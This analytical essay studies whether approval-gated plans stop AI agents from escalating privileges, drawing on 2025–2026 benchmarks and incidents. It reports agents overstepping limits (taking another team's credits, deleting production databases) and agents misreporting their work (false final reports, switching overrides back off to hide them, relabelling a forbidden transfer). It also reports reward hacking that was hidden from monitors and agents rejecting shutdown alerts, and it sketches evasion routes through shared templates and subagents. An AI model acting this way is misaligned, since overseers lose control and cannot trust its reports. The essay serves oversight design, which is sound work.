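Developers train agents partly by trial and error. The agent attempts a task many times, a scoring rule rewards some attempts, and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. If approval of the plan contributes to the reward, either directly or because the agent cannot finish the task without it, the agent will learn to write plans that reviewers approve, whether or not those plans describe what it will do.

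Suppose an agent tries two ways of declaring the GPU job. In the candid version, it names the assigned account and warns that it may need to ask for another. Reviewers approve this version 60% of the time, because the warning worries some of them. In the vague version, the agent promises to use "an account with sufficient quota", and reviewers approve it 90% of the time. If the agent finishes 80% of approved jobs, it earns the reward in 48% of attempts with the candid version and 72% with the vague one. Training will therefore favor the vague version, even if the agent never plans to deceive anyone and no single reviewer makes a glaring mistake.

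Reviewers would probably not notice the change from the plans alone. Oota and colleagues had a language model grade the quality of ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, based only on the goal, the available tools and the plan. Plans that DeepSeek wrote for the ordinary ReAct loop scored 2.84 on average, but the agent completed only 48% of the tasks. For individual tasks, the correlation between a plan's grade and success never exceeded 0.18. A reward for good-looking plans would therefore be only weakly related to how well the work turned out, let alone to whether the plan was accurate.

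Longer tasks add a further incentive, because in ordinary reinforcement learning a reward at the end of a task also strengthens the early steps that led to it. An agent could therefore learn to write a plan whose wording leaves room for a shortcut several steps later. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to prevent this. Their method rewards each step according to an overseer's judgment of whether it is a good idea, and the later outcome does not affect that reward. The overseer may consider future consequences, but the agent gains nothing from an early step whose benefit the overseer does not recognise.

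In one MONA experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy, because these made the program easier to write. With MONA, an overseer judged the tests on their own merits, so the model no longer gained reward by making them easy. Applied to declarations, the method would stop an agent from being rewarded for vague wording because it helped later. The agent could still learn which wording the overseer likes, so if the overseer prefers confident plans with no warnings, it will learn to leave the warnings out.

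In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat the tests. The model often wrote in its private reasoning that it intended to cheat, and a second model could detect the cheating by reading that reasoning. When the researchers also penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed this intention, it continued to cheat but often no longer wrote about it.

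Applying this result to declarations is an inference, because an agent writes a declaration for a reviewer, unlike its private reasoning. If anything, the risk should be greater for declarations, because the agent needs approval and so already has a reason to make them look acceptable. If a developer penalised every declaration that mentioned an elevated account, agents might mention such accounts less often but make just as many submissions under them.

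A better reward would depend on whether the declaration was accurate. After each run, software could compare the declared accounts, hosts and spending with the log and penalise undeclared use. It must also penalise overly broad declarations, or the agent will learn to declare every account it might use. Requests to amend a declaration should carry no penalty, because a penalty would teach the agent not to ask. The comparison should leave out harmless changes in the order of steps, so that training does not teach the agent to persist with a bad plan.

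## Whether declarations catch instrumental escalation or move it into undeclared steps

Requiring declarations can have three outcomes for an instrumental escalation. If the agent declares the step and the reviewer refuses it, the escalation is caught. The prospect of refusal may instead lead the agent to take the step undeclared, or to reach the same result through steps that look harmless. The requirement has no effect if the agent had not yet thought of the step when it wrote the declaration. Several benchmarks from 2026 measured how often, and under what conditions, agents exceed the permissions they were granted. The benchmarks were not designed to test declarations, but their results suggest which of these outcomes to expect.

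### Shortcuts around a blocked route

The GPU job comes from a benchmark of seven such tasks. Each gives an agent at a command line an official way to do a job and a shortcut that would also work. In one task, the agent has to keep a cloud service from running out of credits and could take them from another team. In another, it has to finish releasing new software and could override a maintenance block. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran ten models through eight versions of all seven tasks, three times each, for 1,680 runs. They judged nearly every run by the final state of the files and services rather than by the agent's own account. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%.

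The table shows how often they did so in each version. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report the counts for the baseline and the blocked route, and the other counts are calculated from the differences and the total they give.

| Version of the task | Shortcut taken (of 210 runs) |
|---|---|
| Baseline: official route works, rules forbid the shortcut | 4 |
| Baseline, with the agent under observation | 6 |
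| Rules are vague about the shortcut | 14 |
| Task described as critical | 4 |
| Task described as critical, with existential stakes | 3 |
| Rules permit the shortcut | 17 |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it is useless | 1 |
| Official route blocked, rules forbid the shortcut | 37 |

Blocking the official route raised the shortcut rate from 1.9% to 17.6%, whereas describing the task as critical had no effect. Both results fit the earlier condition for taking the elevated account, $(p_e - p_o)V > c$. When the official route was open, agents nearly always succeeded through it, so the shortcut's advantage, $p_e - p_o$, was close to zero and raising the value of success, $V$, made little difference. Blocking the route reduced $p_o$ to zero and made the advantage large. No version combined a critical task with a blocked route, where the same reasoning would predict even more shortcuts.

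The 5.1% figure includes 18 cases, out of 86, in which the rules permitted the shortcut, so it is not quite a rate of escalation. Two Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. Three tasks account for 73, and the GPU job is not among them. So although the elevated account is a convenient example, agents in this benchmark were more likely to escalate in other ways, such as taking another team's credits.

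The effect of blocking the official route suggests that the need to escalate often arises after a reviewer would have approved the plan. The official tools were still available in the blocked version, and the agent had to use them to learn that they would not finish the job. If every agent had declared in advance what it then tried first, a reviewer would have seen the shortcut in at most 9 of the 83 cases where it clearly served the task. In the other 74, the agent tried the official route first, so its plan would have deserved approval.

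This is an inference, because the benchmark did not require declarations. The workspace contained the relevant tools and documents from the start, so agents might have declared some of the shortcuts on a form that included the question "What will you do if this fails?"

### What the agents disclosed

An agent that discovers a shortcut late can still disclose it before using it. In 78 of the 83 cases that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues audited, the agent's messages connected the shortcut to the task, for example by presenting a transfer of credits as a way to protect the service. But an agent can explain the purpose of a step without telling the user that it breaks a rule, and the audit did not record how often agents disclosed the rule-breaking.

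In 69 of the 83 cases in the audit, the agent had opened the policy or another document that stated the limit before it acted. In 12 more, a tool had returned an explicit warning. So in 81 cases the agent already had the facts it needed to write an honest amendment if the harness had demanded one then, although having a rule in its context does not prove that the model understood it.

Some of the final reports were false. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the controls that would have shut down an expensive training run, then reported that it had avoided bypassing them. The rules in that version permitted the change, so the agent had no breach to hide. Kimi K2.6 edited a file so that the system no longer treated the official route as blocked, then reported that it had not modified the cost controls. GPT-5.5 faced the same budget shortfall that led another model to take 500 credits, but reported it and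 left the task unfinished.

### Giving agents a way to report the obstacle

A small follow-up comes closer to testing the amendment stage. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reran the blocked version of the three tasks with the most shortcuts, using the two Gemini models. The agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. They then tried three remedies separately: giving the agents a general reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking policy, stating the task's rule in the prompt, and providing a tool for recording the obstacle. A report made with the tool counted as finishing the task, provided the agent had tried the official route.

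Each remedy cut the number of shortcuts to 4 in 18 runs. The reporting tool was no better at preventing shortcuts than a reminder, although samples this small could hide a real difference. But the tool's other 14 runs all ended with a report that somebody could act on. With the reminder or the stated rule, most of the runs without a shortcut just ended with the task incomplete.

The remaining shortcuts show that an agent's willingness to report is not enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the reporting tool in one run, but only after overriding the maintenance block and finishing the release. In other runs, Gemini 3 Flash switched the override on, completed the release and switched it off again, so a check of the final settings would have found nothing wrong. The harness has to block the action until the agent has reported it and someone has responded.

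In one run, an agent seems to have escalated by giving a prohibited step a new description. Gemini 3.1 Pro transferred credits from another team, then reversed the transfer to comply with the rule against it. Later it reclassified the other team's credits as an internal resource of the platform and transferred them again. A reviewer who saw only the new description might well have approved the second transfer.

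### Escalation in longer struggles

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) found even less escalation. They had seven models administer a Linux computer, with ten consecutive tasks in each conversation. A judging model looked for power-seeking, which they define as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. It flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks (1.82%), and human reviewers upheld 40 of those flags. The corrected estimates for individual models ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

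The rates are low partly because these tasks had a workable legitimate route and the judge's instructions allowed routine use of administrator rights even when the task did not need them. Some of the flagged behavior also looks more like confusion than an attempt to gain power. Gemini 2.5 Pro could read the names of later tasks in its instructions, and it sometimes started on one before anyone assigned it, guessing at what the task involved. The cause matters little for a declaration scheme, because a harness could refuse any work outside the current task.

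Power-seeking was more common when agents struggled. The judge flagged 8.7% of the tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer, and the pattern held when Azarm and colleagues compared runs of the same task. A longer run also has more steps at which something can go wrong. If the short tasks averaged four turns and the long ones 18, a constant risk per turn would by itself raise the rate to about

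$$1 - 0.99^{18/4} \approx 4.4\%,$$

or half of what they observed. The rest would be consistent with agents looking for other routes as the ordinary ones fail. But the relationship was significant within only two of the models, and one of them was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose confusion may also have grown as the task went on.

Agents sometimes announced their actions. In some sessions, the agent was told it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. Claude Opus 4.6 then went back to repair earlier tasks, and wrote openly that it was at 69% and wanted to get above the threshold. A reviewer could easily have refused this, but the explanation arrived together with the command, and nobody had to approve either. Such openness helps a declaration scheme only if the statement is checked before the agent acts.

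A reviewer must also be able to withdraw an approval. Azarm and colleagues sent the agents security alerts telling them to abandon their work, with a code already in the agents' instructions. Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts, reasoning that they came as user messages and were probably from an impostor. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of its runs and asked for better proof of authority. This caution would be useful against a real attacker, but it also means that a written order may not stop the agent, as in the OpenClaw inbox incident.

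### When the user states the limits

Agents can overstep even when no obstacle blocks their task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks for a folder to be tidied. The folder holds two obvious pieces of rubbish, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of some production passwords. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five, though nothing prevented it from deleting only the rubbish.

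To measure the effect of stated limits, Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether they included a paragraph describing what the user had consented to. They ran both versions in Claude Code with its permission checks switched off. Removing the paragraph raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action from 0.0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6.

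Because the comparison was controlled, the paragraph did make the difference in those scenarios, but the size of the effect is doubtful. The 76 scenarios were a hand-picked set in which the effect was likely to be large. In a broader set of 500, where the wording, the files and the number of distractions also varied, the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points and was no longer statistically detectable. Results on the smaller set also varied widely between rounds. With MiniMax-M2.7 and no paragraph, one round gave 21.1% and another 6.6%.

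The paragraph is also written by the user, whereas a declaration is written by the agent. A user who writes "delete only temporary files" knows what they want to keep. An agent that has misjudged the limits will repeat the mistake in its declaration, perhaps as "delete files that are no longer needed". The declaration would resemble the user's paragraph only after a reviewer corrected it and the harness showed the agent the corrected version. That might reduce overstepping, but Qu and colleagues did not test it.

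They also compared four harnesses on the 500 scenarios, using the same three models in each. OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing, had rates of 0.2% to 4.5%. The others, which let the agent carry on by default, had rates of 5.4% to 27.7%. These results don't establish that asking prevents overstepping, because OpenHands came out worst when many of the same researchers repeated the comparison with a different method in *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The right-hand columns below show the *SNARE* results.

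| Harness | *Overeager Coding Agents*: range over three models | *Overeager Coding Agents*: Sonnet 4.6 | *SNARE*: average over five models | *SNARE*: Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 0.2–4.5% | 1.1% | 36.2% | 42.8% |
| Claude Code | 11.8–27.7% | 27.7% | 14.6% | 19.6% |
| Codex | 5.4–13.5% | 5.4% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.0–13.1% | 10.4% | 11.2% | 11.0% |

SNARE was built to provoke overeager actions. For each pairing of harness and model, it directs more runs to the kinds of scenario that have already produced them, and it adds pressure to the prompt or the files. It also counts adding or removing any file without a request as overeager, even if the user would have welcomed the change. These differences may explain the reversal, since a harness whose agents leave many harmless files behind would do badly under SNARE. But two rankings this far apart cannot support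 a firm claim that asking made OpenHands safer in the earlier comparison. Both rankings suggest that the harness matters at least as much as the model.

### When the agent asks the user

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded a user's instructions into 286 tasks. In one task, a user asks an agent to work out why some code will not compile and to consult a forum. The request covers reading the forum but not posting on it, yet the agent posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account and then reports the correct fix.

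The 6,864 runs covered every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate was almost the same at low and high reasoning effort, so more reasoning did not generally help. The rate was also not clearly lower when the action would directly harm safety or privacy (17.9%) than when it would not (20.8%).

Unlike in the blocked version of the GPU job, the agent in Zhang and colleagues' task always had a legitimate way to finish, yet about 19% of the runs that completed the task still included an unauthorised action. Late obstacles therefore cannot explain all overstepping. Many of these agents had probably failed to notice a limit, or thought the extra step too minor to mention. A detailed declaration might catch more of these cases than cases where an obstacle appears later, because the agent could know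 about the step before starting.

Agents could also ask a simulated user questions, and the user refused any proposal that went beyond the instructions. In about a third of the runs, the agent asked a question before finishing the task. The rate of unauthorised actions was 14.0% in those runs and 21.6% in the others. After adjustment for the model, harness, reasoning effort and kind of task, the odds of an unauthorised action were about 40% lower when the agent had asked.

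The agents themselves decided whether to ask, so the difference may not be an effect of asking. An agent careful enough to ask may also be careful in other ways. Even if asking caused the whole difference and every agent asked, the overall rate would fall by only just over a quarter, from 19.2% to 14.0%. An agent can ask a sensible question about one step and then take a different step without asking. Real users would probably also be less reliable than the simulated one, which never tired of questions or approved a step by mistake.

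### What the comparisons show about declarations

The results are easy to overstate because they concern limits and questions from different people, and only some come from controlled comparisons.

| Comparison | Rate of overstepping | Kind of evidence | Source of the limit or question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official route blocked or open | 17.6% or 1.9% | Controlled | The organisation's rules |
| Statement of scope absent or present (GLM-4.6) | 17.1% or 0.0% | Controlled, hand-picked scenarios | The user |
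| Reporting tool absent or present (Gemini) | 13 or 4 of 18 runs | Controlled, very small | The agent, after meeting an obstacle |
| Other harnesses or OpenHands | 5.4–27.7% or 0.2–4.5% | Whole products compared, ranking later reversed | The harness, which differs in many other ways |
| User not consulted or consulted | 21.6% or 14.0% | Correlation | The agent, when it chose to ask |

None of these benchmarks required an agent to submit a declaration before acting. The closest test is in *Intent Contracts*, where telling the agent to write a declaration that no reviewer would see made no clear difference.

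A direct test would assign the same tasks at random to agents with and without a declaration requirement, and block the official route after approval in some of them. It would also have to count the right thing. Let $U_0$ be the number of escalations without the requirement, $C$ the number that reviewers refuse when agents declare them, and $U_1$ the number that still happen. If refusing an escalation simply removes it, then

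$$U_1 = U_0 - C.$$

Suppose 176 in 1,000 runs escalate without the requirement, the rate in the blocked tasks, and reviewers refuse 40 declared escalations. If 136 escalations still happen, the scheme has caught 40 and moved none. If 160 still happen, other escalations have in effect replaced 24 of the 40. The reviewers' records would show 40 refusals in both cases, so an organisation that counts only refusals cannot tell whether its scheme is working. This comparison gives only the net effect, because a requirement might make some agents more careful while driving others to hide steps.

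Such an experiment is feasible if it uses tasks with obstacles. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the rate from 17.6%, it would need about 230 independent runs with the requirement and 230 without. With the baseline rate of 1.9%, it would need about 2,400 of each.

### Where an escalation can go

Until someone runs this experiment, designers of a disclosure scheme have to reason from where an escalation could escape review. At least four places seem likely, and different stages of the scheme cover them.

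A need can arise after approval, as when the quota turns out to be too small. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a pre-release software check failed, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. No review of the original plan would have found this step, because the agent had no reason to plan it. The amendment stage could catch it, but only if the harness blocks the step until it is approved, since an agent that considers the option a minor detail will not think to ask.

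An agent can also escalate without leaving its declared plan if a plan item is too broad. In another case from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code). The agent listed branches on the shared server whose names matched a pattern and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Review can catch this if the declaration has to name its targets. The agent can't name them before it has looked, so the two-step approval that Zhou and Zhang suggest would suit this case, with approval first for a read-only search and then for the exact list of deletions.

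Naming the target in a plan is sometimes still not enough. In a SNARE scenario, a user asks for an old database to be moved to a new format, and agents in all four harnesses copied production passwords from a settings file into the files they produced. A reviewer would expect a plan item such as "write the migration script", but the script's contents do not exist when the reviewer reads the plan. Only a check of the finished file, or a declared list of the secrets the agent may read, would catch the copied passwords.

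An escalation may be spread over several steps, each permitted by the grant. Suppose the agent is allowed to edit a shared job template, and another team's nightly program uses the elevated account to submit whatever the template contains. The agent adds its training job to the template and waits for the program to submit it. The agent never selects the elevated account, and editing the template is an approved step, so a harness that checks one call at a time would allow it. To catch the escalation, the harness has to track effects across steps and show the reviewer what they lead to, as the consequence display did in the invoice case. It would be simpler to have the cluster report every job that runs on the agent's behalf, whoever submits it.

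The fourth place is delegation to a subagent, where the record of what the user authorised can be lost. The subagent gets its instructions from the main agent, and to a classifier that reviews only the subagent's conversation, they look like the user's. If the main agent writes "submit this under the elevated account", a subagent that obeys appears to have full authority. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the work when the main agent hands it over, while it is still clear that the agent made the choice. It also checks the subagent's whole record when the results come back, but then only adds a warning, because the actions have already happened. In a declaration scheme, the harness should attach the user's original authorisation to every subagent and let the main agent narrow it but not widen it.

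The declaration itself helps more in some of these four places than in others. At the review stage, better wording can fix a broad plan item. In the other three, the declaration is mostly a record for the harness to compare with later events. Without that comparison, the escalation goes through even if the original plan was honest.

### Incidents from real use

In April 2026, a coding agent running a Claude model in the editor Cursor deleted the production database of the company PocketOS. Qu and colleagues cite this as an example of overeager behavior. By the customer's account, the deletion took nine seconds, came without a confirmation prompt, and also destroyed the backups, which were stored in the same place.

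Nobody could have interrupted the agent in nine seconds, so the deletion had to be stopped before it began. A plan in ordinary prose might not have helped, because "migrate the database" sounds harmless. An enforced declaration would have helped if its list of resources the agent could delete had left out the production database. A person asked to approve the command would also have needed to know that the backups were in the same place, which the command itself might not have shown.

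An agent's explanation of why it acted as it did, given when people ask after such an incident, is not evidence of its reasons, though it can read like a confession. The model writes the explanation afterwards from the record of what happened and the wording of the question, and an accusing question can prompt an apology that fits the accusation. The false reports in the benchmark runs show that agents can misdescribe even their actions, which are easier to check than their reasons. Investigators would learn more by running the same model again in a copy of the situation.

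In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that sells programming tools, destroyed a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The losses included records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. People had already set the limit, so a declaration by the agent that it would make no changes during the freeze would only have repeated it. They could have enforced the limit by removing the agent's permission to change the database until the freeze ended.

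Anthropic describes three attempted escalations at its own offices that auto mode's classifier blocked. It chose them to show the classifier working, so they don't show how often escalations get through, but they do show where escalations arise. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The original plan was fine, and the need for another way to share the report arose only after the upload failed, so only a block at the moment of publication could have led to an amendment of the declared plan.

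In another case, Claude tried to stop processes in about two thousand containers on a computing cluster, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The session had been running for a long time, so anything the user had approved at the start was long past. If the agent had declared a limit on the number of processes it could stop, the harness could have counted against that limit, even if each process had looked like a legitimate target.

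The third is the billing case, in which Claude sought full administrative control. A declaration that repeated the request, "set up read-only billing access", would have summarized the goal fairly and passed review. A required field for the role would have made Claude name either a read-only role or the administrative one. If it named the administrative role, the reviewer could have refused it at the start. If it named the read-only role and then tried to use the administrative one, the harness could have stopped it by comparing the two names, without judging what the user meant.
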